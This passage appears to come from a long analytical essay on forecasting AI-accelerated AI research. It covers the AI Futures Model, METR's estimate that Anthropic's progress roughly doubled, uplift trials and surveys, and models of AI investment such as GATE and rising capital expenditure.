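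This measure doesn't require deciding how long a task an Automated Coder must be able to do, but it relies on estimates of uplift, which often come from the people using the AI. The August version also assumed that a new AI must be trained before any software improvements can be used, which lowered the predicted chance of a very fast takeoff.

Kokotajlo and Lifland still disagreed. For the period after the Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project attributes most of the difference to how quickly research taste improves, a rate that Kokotajlo put at 3 in August and Lifland at 2.3. Their disagreement about when the Automated Coder would arrive depended more on intuition. Kokotajlo felt that recent progress in coding pointed to 2027 or perhaps 2028, and Lifland felt it would take longer.

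METR's findings at Anthropic brought their forecasts closer together. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would have without AI's help. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The estimate put AI's contribution five months ahead of the original AI 2027 scenario. The original model, which had a known mathematical error, had therefore come closer to this figure than its more careful replacement. The correction may have made the effect of early automation too weak in the model, although that doesn't justify the error.

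All the forecasters now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that an AI will beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028.

The February 2027 median in the new forecast comes from keeping only simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times in November 2026. In the typical remaining simulation, AI's research taste already matched that of a median human researcher in September. Also requiring a 1.2-times speed-up in May gives a later date, because it implies that AI's contribution is growing more slowly. These results warrant caution because the method relies on the small share of simulations that match an observation the model had just failed to predict,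 and Lifland and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about why it failed.

Simpler methods that leave out further acceleration give somewhat later dates. Extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extrapolating employees' own estimates of their uplift gives mid-2028. The argument for 2027 therefore doesn't depend entirely on the loop getting stronger.

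In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the forecasters attribute too much of the acceleration to AI labour. Anthropic may also have given its researchers more computing power for experiments. In one model that Tadepalli cites, doubling the growth of this computing power makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helps no more than before. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, so the increase could itself be a response to AI. But if the extra computing power came from giving experiments a larger share of the company's chips, it would speed up progress only temporarily, like the shift towards reinforcement learning.

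Tadepalli also questions the step from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that beats experts in every field. Other fields may require data that better AI research can't supply, and evidence from inside an AI company can't show whether they do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, is closer to the forecasters. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

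## Measuring whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project disagree about how much AI contributed to Anthropic's recent acceleration. Past data can't show who is right. Before 2025, AI did so little AI research that its effect can't be separated from the effects of other changes, which is why Kwa thought testing the eight-parameter model on earlier years was probably not feasible. Since then, AI has contributed to the trends that forecasters extend, so nobody can observe how fast research would have gone without it.

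### Counting the same help twice

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model treated the current pace of progress as what it would have been without AI. This caused little error while AI's help was negligible. But the forecasters used that pace to estimate how much the time horizon rises for a given increase in effective compute. They then applied that estimate to a future in which AI speeds up research, so they counted AI's present help twice.

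Suppose that researchers would have raised effective compute tenfold last year without AI, but raised it about 18-fold with AI's help. That is an increase of 1.25 orders of magnitude instead of 1. Suppose also that the time horizon doubled four times that year, and that AI will help exactly as much next year.

| Step | Correct calculation | Calculation that counts AI twice |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's growth in effective compute | 1.25 factors of ten | 1 factor of ten |
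| Horizon doublings per factor of ten | 3.2 | 4 |
| Next year's growth in effective compute | 1.25 factors of ten | 1.25 factors of ten |
| Forecast for next year | 4 doublings | 5 doublings |

In the second forecast, progress speeds up by 25%, even though AI's contribution hasn't changed. If the Automated Coder were eight doublings away, this forecast would have it arriving in 19 months instead of 24. The error grows with AI's contribution. If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast, as Lifland and colleagues estimated for Anthropic in November, the same mistake would lead to a forecast of 6.8 doublings a year instead of four.

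The corrected forecast should still include AI's help, but it should speed up the trend only by as much as that help increases. If AI's contribution rises from 1.25 times to 1.5 times, the right forecast is 4.8 doublings (4 × 1.5 ÷ 1.25), not six. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much AI helps today, and most published figures don't measure this.

### From faster coding to faster progress

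The claim that AI has made research three times as fast could mean any of four things. The last column of the table traces one gain through all four.

| Quantity | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on one task | How much sooner a researcher finishes a given piece of work | 5 times, for coding |
| Output per researcher | How much useful work she does in a week | 1.67 times |
| Speed of research overall | How quickly the company improves its software | 1.32 times |
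| Growth in capability | How quickly its models get better | 1.19 times |

In this example, coding takes up half of a researcher's week and AI helps with nothing else. What used to be a week's work now takes 0.6 of a week, so she gets 1.67 times as much done. But software research also needs chips for experiments, and the company has no more of those than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

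speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

With the same chips, 1.67 times the labour makes software progress 1.32 times as fast. If software supplies 60% of the growth in effective compute and bigger training runs supply the rest, capability grows 1.19 times as fast. That gain fades unless AI's help keeps increasing, because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner.

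Anthropic's figures on code show how much the choice of measure matters. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If coding is half the job and the other half goes no faster, a standard economic formula puts the increase in output per researcher at the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times. Greenblatt's equation converts that to about 1.8 times the speed of research.

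Both results are too high if the extra code is less useful than the old code. Developers in a METR trial wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. When code takes less effort to write, people also tend to build things they wouldn't have bothered with before. A comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls the share of work done by AI a relatively useless measure because it doesn't account for how AI changes what work a company does.

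Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from capability growth to the research labour it requires. For AI to double the growth in capability, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. After months of faster progress, the remaining improvements are harder to find, so the increase needed today may be about tenfold. That would be like every researcher working ten times as fast, which is worth much more than having ten times as many researchers.

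Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. Their report would be weak confirmation at best, because people have badly misjudged their own uplift before.

### Trials and staff surveys

A randomised trial is the most reliable way to measure how much AI speeds up a task. In early 2025, METR ran one in which experienced open-source developers did real work on their projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. With AI, tasks took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they still thought AI had cut their time by 20%, according to a METR chart that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced.

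The developers averaged five years' experience on their projects, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. They reported that AI did worse in such large and complex projects, and that their own experience made it hard for AI to help. So the result may not apply to short research programs written from scratch, and it certainly doesn't apply to the AIs of late 2026.

METR ran a later trial with better AI, but selection effects made its results unreliable. Developers who expected AI to be very useful were less willing to take part because they might be randomly assigned to work without it, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. If AI doubled the speed of half of all developers and did not change the speed of the rest, and the first half stayed away, the trial would find no effect.

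The raw results implied speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thinks are too low. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made their time on each task hard to measure. METR believes AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than a year before, but regards the trial as very weak evidence of how much. Measuring the speed-up will probably get harder, because the more useful AI becomes, the fewer people will agree to work without it.

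Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI, but they depend on people's impressions. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff put their uplift at about four times on average, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. The developers in METR's first trial believed they were 1.25 times as fast with AI when they were 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their true uplift in April was about 2.7 times.

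The AI Futures Project argues that the trend in these surveys is still informative, because a constant bias couldn't produce such a steep rise. That is fair, but the bias may not be constant. When staff have just received an impressive new model, their enthusiasm could easily rise faster than their productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, named after the Claude model that staff were rating, asks Anthropic to publish the survey question, how long people spent answering it, and whether the company finds the answers meaningful.

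Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 also used a staff survey to argue that AI was not close to automating research. METR reviewed that argument in May and found that the survey gave little evidence either way about the overall risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence such as its own tests of the model. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it.

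### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment measures growth in capability directly, so it doesn't depend on how productive people feel. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

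The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall judgement is that the pace has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old pace.

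With models from all developers included, the figure falls to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Adding unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. That reading is much harder to defend when the internal models are included.

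dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a milder version of that reading, with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, matched the data quite well. Separating the jump from the slope matters for forecasting because only the steeper slope continues to add growth next year.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would raise it to about 1.7 times, which matches Lifland and colleagues' estimate. Forecasters need this number more than any other, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR says much of the redacted evidence has more than one plausible interpretation. Still, Mowshowitz notes that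 METR's team hadn't expected a large acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so they were probably not seeing what they wanted to see.

Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's, although its public wording suggested otherwise. The public version of its August risk report said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

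The index covers well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are already near the top of many of its benchmarks. METR is unsure how far the acceleration extends to messier real-world work. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life".

### Evidence from OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company's research organisation ran AI agents for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Fortune (2026) described this as more than three days of research output per human workday, but the figure measures how long the agents ran, and agents can run without producing anything useful. Each researcher who ran experiments was also running more of them than ever, though OpenAI noted that it had many more chips to run them on.

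In November, OpenAI added estimates of how often agents finish research tasks without human help, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises:

| Tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These are real improvements, but they speed up research much less than the rise in completion rates might suggest. Suppose two-to-four-hour tasks make up a fifth of a researcher's week. Raising the completion rate from 23% to 46% then saves her less than 5% of the week, even if she spends no time checking the results. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so the rate can rise because they have learned what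 agents are good at. In its November report, OpenAI lists lines of code and experiments as research outputs alongside a capability index, but only the index measures whether the models got better.

Steady growth in a capability index would show that progress hadn't accelerated, but AI could still be contributing to it. If improvements are getting harder to find, AI may be keeping the growth rate from falling, just as a growing number of researchers kept Moore's law steady.

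Very little of what OpenAI's agents write is high-level planning, and people still decide which ideas to pursue. AI can still speed up research a good deal by testing those ideas faster. But if good ideas are scarcer than the capacity to test them, the speedup will reach a limit sooner than the recent trend suggests.

### Other explanations for faster progress

Capability growth has nearly doubled before, when AI did little AI research, so a doubling alone is not evidence of a research loop. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the speedup starting in April 2024. Reasoning models have gained 14 points a year on the index, compared with 6 for other models. The 2024 speedup doesn't explain Anthropic's recent acceleration, however, because METR's comparison period begins at about the same time, in March 2024.

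Larger reinforcement-learning runs could still explain part of the recent acceleration. If so, progress should have sped up most on tasks with checkable answers. The earlier acceleration offers some support for this, because progress didn't speed up on one of the four measures that Epoch AI studied. That measure gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. But the measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared. METR thinks that something other than AI's help probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025.

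METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause of the acceleration, a point *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also emphasises. But more computing power for experiments could still have contributed. Tadepalli calculates that if Anthropic gave its researchers more chips in proportion to AI's help, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% when those chips are counted separately. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If labour and experiment compute rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale in Greenblatt's equation, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

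A forecaster estimating the strength of the whole loop should count those chips as part of AI's effect, because AI's usefulness was the reason for buying or reassigning them. But a regulator considering a limit on experiment compute needs to know the chips' effect separately from AI's direct effect.

The answer also affects what the acceleration implies about later bottlenecks. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reasons that if extra labour has already doubled the pace, the strongest claims that experiments will hold research back must be wrong, although a bottleneck could still appear later. That inference is much weaker if the company was also adding chips for experiments. Davidson also points out that anyone who doubts AI's contribution needs another explanation for the faster progress, perhaps that each unit of research effort now achieves more. That would also strengthen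 the feedback loop, but only if the higher yield lasts, and a one-off gain from reinforcement learning wouldn't last.

These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | What should happen | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| AI does more of the research | Software improves faster with the same staff and chips, some time after researchers get a better model | Progress of teams with and without the newest model |
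| More compute for experiments | The pace levels off when experiments stop getting more chips | Chips used for experiments each quarter |
| Larger reinforcement-learning runs | Gains are concentrated on tasks with checkable answers | Reinforcement-learning compute for each model, and scores on tasks it didn't train on |
| A single jump to a larger model | Progress returns to its old slope | Scores of successive models of the same size |

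A company could run the first test by withholding its newest model from randomly chosen teams for a month. Whole teams can't drop out as easily as individual volunteers, so this would avoid much of the selection problem in METR's trials. It would be expensive, and a month may be too short for better research to lead to better models. In the METR note, Kwa suggests cheaper measurements, such as repeating uplift studies over time and giving older models the tasks people now give newer ones. Getting the figures on chips requires no experiment, since every developer already knows how it divides its computing power.

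## Investment that follows capability

The number of chips a developer can divide up depends on how much the company and its investors will spend. Some forecasting models fix the path of this spending in advance, some speed it up by a set amount once AI becomes useful enough, and some calculate how much investors would choose to spend, given what they expect AI to earn.

### Preset paths and Davidson's "wake-up"

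The AI Futures Model takes the leading company's computing power for each year from a series set in advance. The company therefore buys the same chips whether AI automates coding in 2027 or coding still needs people in 2035. This is reasonable for the next year or two, because companies order data centres long before they open, but it becomes less plausible further ahead. The choice of series also matters, since slower growth in chips and staff by itself delayed the projected arrival of the superhuman coder by about a year.

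The Full Takeoff Model, from Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, assumes as a rule of thumb that investors "wake up" when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. From then on, the labour and equipment used in hardware research grow by about 17% a year instead of 4%, and the labour used in software research grows by 25% instead of 20%. World spending on computing power for AI doubles about every three years, and the share of AI chips used for the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap.

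Davidson roughly estimated these rates from cases where demand for an industry's product suddenly soared, such as munitions in wartime, or American defence and space research after the Second World War. He didn't model whether the money would come from AI revenue or from outside investors. Capability therefore changes the growth of spending once, at the threshold. After that, spending follows nearly the same path however much AI companies earn, apart from a boost if AI raises world output.

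Actual spending rose earlier and faster than the rule implies. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) added up the capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings) of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The total stayed at about $150 billion in 2022 and 2023, then rose to $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts from the first half of 2026 implied $755 billion for 2026. With that forecast, spending doubles about every 14 months from 2024 to 2026, instead of every three years. The totals include some warehouses and offices, so they are only loosely comparable with Davidson's figure, but this can't explain such a large difference.

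Investment also took off before AI reached the threshold. *Takeoff speeds update* estimates that AI could do only about 2.5% of AI research tasks in late 2024. It could presumably do less of other work. Investors seem to have responded to what they expected AI to do soon.

### Spending out of revenue

A model can include the investment feedback loop by making spending depend on AI revenue. Suppose an AI company spends a fixed share of each year's revenue on the next year's computing power, chip prices stay constant, and revenue scales as compute to the power *a*. If *a* is 0.8, a 10% increase in compute raises revenue by about 8%. The company starts with a fourfold increase in compute.

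When *a* is 0.8, quadrupling compute multiplies revenue by 4^0.8, or 3.0, so the next year's purchase is 3.0 times as large. The year after that, the purchase grows by a factor of 3.0^0.8, or 2.4. Each entry below gives the growth factor for that year, followed by the total growth so far.

| Year | *a* = 0.8 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 (total 4) | 4 (total 4) | 4 (total 4) |
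| 2 | 3.0 (total 12) | 4 (total 16) | 5.3 (total 21) |
| 3 | 2.4 (total 29) | 4 (total 64) | 7.4 (total 155) |
| 4 | 2.0 (total 60) | 4 (total 256) | 11 (total 1,700) |
| 5 | 1.8 (total 106) | 4 (total 1,024) | 18 (total 30,000) |

When *a* is 0.8, the exponents 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … sum to 5, so total growth can never exceed 4^5, or about 1,000-fold. When *a* is 1.2, each increase is larger than the last, and the equation sets no limit on total growth. The threshold is 1, as it is for returns to research in the research loop. The economic term in Davidson and colleagues' condition for explosive growth follows the same logic.

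Cheaper chips remove the 1,000-fold limit. If computing power per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, as Bio Anchors assumed, the same budget buys 1.32 times as much compute each year. With *a* at 0.8, spending triples in the second year, so compute grows by 3.0 × 1.32, or about fourfold, and it continues to grow at that rate every year. Steady growth in compute therefore doesn't show that the revenue loop can sustain itself. Spending would still triple each year, and a budget of $400 billion would reach the size of the world economy in about five years. Growth would have to slow well before then, most likely because *a* would fall, since customers can't keep raising their spending on AI at that pace.

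### Money from outside

AI companies don't have to wait for revenue before they invest. Suppose that *a* is still 0.8 and chip prices are constant, but investors expect fourfold growth to continue and pay for whatever the company can't afford.

| Year | Compute bought | Compute that revenue would pay for | Share paid for by investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| 2 | 16 | 12 | 24% |
| 3 | 64 | 37 | 43% |
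| 4 | 256 | 111 | 56% |

With investors' money, the company has 64 times its original compute after three years, while on revenue alone it would have had 60 times after four. A chart of compute would show a perfectly steady trend, and a forecaster who saw only that chart would conclude that *a* was 1. To see that growth would be slower on revenue alone, the forecaster would need to know who paid for the compute.

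If the investors stop after the fourth year, the company can still afford 338 units of compute in the fifth, so compute grows 1.3-fold that year instead of fourfold. If they stop after the sixth year, compute has reached about 4,100 units but revenue supports only 3,100, so spending falls by a quarter even if no investor asks for money back.

Investment can also change suddenly. Revenue usually changes over months or years, as customers sign and cancel contracts, but expectations of revenue can change in a week if a new model disappoints. Spending can therefore fall even while AI is improving, if it improves less than investors expected.

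### How GATE calculates investment

Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE, is the most detailed attempt to calculate how much investors should spend on AI. The model divides each year's world output among consumption, ordinary capital such as factories, and AI (*GATE*, 2025). The AI share pays for chips, data centres, and research on better chips and software. Better software improves every chip already running, while a better chip design helps only with chips made later.

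Buying chips quickly raises their price in the model, because the factories and supply chains behind them take time to expand. With the default settings in Epoch AI's documentation, chips cost nearly four times their normal price when a year's purchases equal half the world's existing stock, and ten times when they equal the whole stock. Chips also wear out or become obsolete at 30% a year.

GATE then splits the effective compute between training AIs and running them. Substantial automation begins once training uses roughly 10^30.5 effective operations. Each further tenfold increase automates about another sixth of all tasks, and every task is automatable at 10^36.5. As in the Full Takeoff Model, extra running compute can replace some training, up to a limit where using 100,000 times as much on a task is as good as making the training run about 300 times larger.

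The AIs join human workers, who move to the tasks that still need people. Those tasks limit how much the AIs can add, though less than one might expect. At the default settings, unlimited AI labour raises the economy's total labour input about 2.5-fold if it covers 30% of tasks, almost sixfold at 50%, and about 350-fold at 90%. More labour raises output, which leaves more to invest in AI the next year.

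In GATE, a "social planner", an imaginary ruler of the world economy, makes all the decisions. The planner chooses the spending path that gives households the most benefit from consumption over their lifetimes, and by default knows exactly what each level of spending will achieve. The planner therefore invests heavily before AI has earned much, so spending comes before capability, whereas in the revenue example it follows capability by a year.

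GATE's research loop is much weaker than its investment loop. In GATE, the input to research is money, so AI speeds up research mainly by making the world richer. The AI Futures Model has a detailed research loop but preset spending. A forecaster can't simply add the two models' results together, because each relies on assumptions in place of the loop it lacks.

### An optimal budget of $25 trillion

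*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that GATE's optimal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. When Epoch AI announced GATE three months earlier, it had put the figure at nearly $20 trillion and called it unrealistic. In the default simulation, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. In the model, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it has automated 50% to 70%.

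Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do every task would capture much of that. If it captured all those wages, bringing full automation forward by six months would be enough to recover $25 trillion of spending.

Potlogea and Ho tested three additions that make the model more cautious:

- Research spillovers, where the benefits of research go partly to competitors and the public. The setting they used divides research spending by ten when calculating what it achieves.
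- Investor uncertainty, with a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks.
- Labour frictions, where people whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks.

Spillovers alone barely changed the 2025 budget, probably because they don't affect the return on buying chips. Adding investor uncertainty cut the budget from 24% of world output to around 15%. With all three additions, the modeled economy still grew by 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and growth became explosive around full automation.

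Actual spending was far lower. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) put the four companies' capital expenditure in 2025 at about $410 billion. Wachter and Wachter's total is lower than that, even though it includes Oracle, partly because their Microsoft figures stop in June 2025.

GATE's budget is about 60 times the $410 billion, but the two figures cover different things. GATE counts chips, chip factories and AI research worldwide, while the company figure leaves out most research salaries and every other company, and includes some spending unrelated to AI. If the true world total were three times as high, at about $1.2 trillion, GATE's budget would still be about 20 times as large, or about 13 times as large with spillovers and investor uncertainty included.

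Potlogea and Ho offer several explanations for the gap. Investors may expect regulation, or heavy taxes on unusually large profits. They may doubt that AI can do physical work cheaply, since that requires robots. They may also dislike risks they can't quantify, assume that the future will resemble the past, or copy each other. Or they may see something important that GATE leaves out. Potlogea and Ho can't identify the main cause, but they think the result is at least some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, and that this evidence should be weighed against the harm AI development could do.

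That inference is weak, because a gap of this size depends more on the model's assumptions than on whether investors are too timid. The uncertainty setting covers only how many tasks AI can ever automate, so the planner still knows how much compute each step towards that limit will take. That number is among the least certain in the field, and Crox's rerun of the Full Takeoff Model used a training requirement thousands of times lower than the original. A real investor loses everything if the requirement turns out to be thousands of times higher than expected. The planner also counts benefits to everybody on Earth, whereas a company counts only its own profits and has to persuade someone to lend it the money.

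### The reviewers' objections

Epoch AI published two reviews of GATE that criticise it on different grounds. In one, the economist Ben Golub praised the model's treatment of hardware and software and recommended publication. His main criticism was that the model uses a single fixed number for how well AI and people complement each other. An AI that starts out doing routine work for experienced staff may later supervise or replace them, and Golub thought that many of the model's predictions might not hold after such a change.

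Golub also wanted the model to include taxes, subsidies and other forces that push real investment above or below the planner's choice. For example, companies may overinvest to claim future monopoly profits in a market where the winner takes nearly everything. He added that it isn't obvious that companies do too little AI research, because they also ignore the risks it creates for others.

In *Comments from Ryan*, Ryan Greenblatt objected mostly to GATE's treatment of the research loop. He thought GATE represented how AI generates revenue, and how that revenue pays for chip factories, better than earlier models did. But he called its assumptions about superhuman AI "fatal". He couldn't see how the model handled AIs becoming better researchers as their training runs grew, or AIs speeding up factory construction. GATE also doesn't separate the compute used for experiments from the rest. Its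 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than the one Greenblatt thought most likely.

The GATE paper concedes many of these points among its limitations, including that one constant can't capture how people and AI work together and that a planner can't represent competition between AI companies. On the research loop, Potlogea and Ho accept that GATE can't produce the kind of software explosion Greenblatt has in mind, because in the model software efficiency can rise by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grows by more than 1,000% that year.

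Potlogea and Ho take the criticism from both directions as a reason for moderate confidence in explosive growth. But errors in opposite directions needn't cancel out, and GATE fails a direct check on investment by a wide margin. They argue more convincingly that adding bottlenecks until the output looks sensible would only force the model to give the expected answer. Fitting it to real data would be better, and *Epoch impact report 2025* lists this as the next step if GATE is to make realistic predictions.

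### Spending and revenue in 2026

Capital expenditure has since grown much faster than revenue alone could have funded. In the table below, the figures up to mid-2026 come from Wachter and Wachter, and the October plans come from *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, 2026).

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, as forecast by mid-year | 2026, as planned in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
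| Amazon | $83 billion | $132 billion | $200 billion | About $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $53 billion | $91 billion | $180 billion | Up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | $44 billion | $65 billion | $175 billion | About $170 billion |
| Meta | $39 billion | $72 billion | $135 billion | Up to $145 billion |
| Oracle | $7 billion | $21 billion | $65 billion | Not included |

The four largest companies were planning to spend up to $740 billion in 2026, about 80% more than the year before. Early in the year, *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) gave an expected total of at least $650 billion for a similar group. A forecaster who used $650 billion as a fixed, exogenous input in the spring would have had too low a figure by the autumn.

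Revenue is harder to track, because the large companies sell so much besides AI. Oracle gives a rough indication. It expects total revenue to rise by about a third, from $67 billion to $90 billion, in its 2027 financial year, while Wachter and Wachter estimate that Oracle's capital expenditure will rise by about 60%. Spending is growing faster than sales, but these figures don't measure *a*, because Oracle also has a large older software business and new data centres take time to fill.

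The amount that revenue has to cover is also growing. If everything the four companies bought in 2026 lost 30% of its value a year, the rate GATE assumes for chips, they would need about $220 billion a year in extra income, after running costs, to cover the depreciation on those purchases. The true figure is lower because buildings and power equipment last longer, but the companies also have to cover the cost of earlier purchases, and investors expect a profit.

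The Next Web (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, reported that the boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning that their capital expenditure exceeded the cash from their operations. A company in this position has to borrow, sell shares or use its savings. Alphabet and Meta still have very profitable advertising businesses, so this isn't a sign of imminent trouble, but it does rule out a simple model in which spending is a fixed share of AI revenue. Oracle arranged $50 billion of financing in February 2026 specifically for the next year's construction.

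A lot of future revenue also depends on other AI companies. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of Amazon's 2027 spending partly on OpenAI's commitment to use two gigawatts of Amazon's AI computing capacity and Anthropic's commitment to use five. These contracts protect Amazon's investment only to the extent that the developers can pay. If investors lost confidence in the developers, the effect would spread to the companies that build data centres for them.

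### Limits from chips and power

Each extra dollar may also buy less compute than the last. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion of profit on $115.8 billion of revenue in the quarter it reported in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct*. More than half of what customers paid was profit. High demand for scarce chips probably explains much of that margin, so this balancing loop would weaken if rival chips became good enough to lower prices.

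Construction takes time however much a company pays. GATE's documentation cites a study of 635 chip factories that took between 1.6 and 2.2 years, depending on the region, to go from the start of construction to production. Larger projects may take longer. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, also from Epoch AI, assumes that every tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute adds a year to the time between deciding to build and having working chips. If past growth continued, a very large computing cluster would be built around 2030, but the longer lead times delay it to about 2035. Training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, because developers can devote a larger share of their chips to them. After that, slower growth in compute would delay AI systems with long time horizons by years.

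Electricity is a separate limit. Anthropic's five gigawatts alone are about the output of five large nuclear reactors. GATE has no separate limit for power supply, and the paper lists one as something to add. If power stations and grid connections are the slowest part to build, doubling the budget would mostly raise prices, and a model that converts dollars into compute at a fixed rate would forecast too much growth.

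A July note by the Federal Reserve (2026) suggests that the main constraint on using AI is shifting from building capacity to paying for it. If customers' willingness to pay does become the tighter limit, the value of *a* will matter more in the next few years than it has so far.

### Capability, expectations or rivalry

If capital followed capability, spending should rise after AI becomes more useful and starts to earn more. The timing partly fits, since ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and the five companies' spending stayed flat in 2023, then rose sharply in 2024. But the size of the increase doesn't fit, because spending has outrun revenue and, in some cases, the companies' entire cash flow. According to the Federal Reserve's note, heavy investment ahead of measurable productivity gains is typical of technologies with uses throughout the economy. Technologies that went on to transform the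 economy followed this pattern, but high spending now doesn't show that AI will transform it too, or when.

Expectations better explain the size of the investment. Wachter and Wachter reverse GATE's approach by starting with actual spending and calculating what companies must believe to justify it. If the last dollar of investment just breaks even, the spending expected for 2027 implies that productivity in the AI sector will rise to about 2.7 times its earlier level. They then allow for a 50% chance of another increase of the same size in each of two later years. Depending on how many of these increases occur, US output by 2030 is 5 to 58 percentage points higher than it would otherwise be, and AI makes up 8% to 39% of the economy.

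In their model, the mere possibility of higher productivity can also justify a large investment. Suppose that capital earns a third of the sector's income and that companies can adjust their capital at once. A 50% chance that productivity will jump 2.7-fold next year then makes it worth holding about 78% more capital today, even if productivity has not yet risen. If new evidence cut that chance to zero, the extra capital would no longer be worth holding. So when the probability of a jump changes, capital can grow very quickly or stop growing just as quickly, even if capability stays the same.

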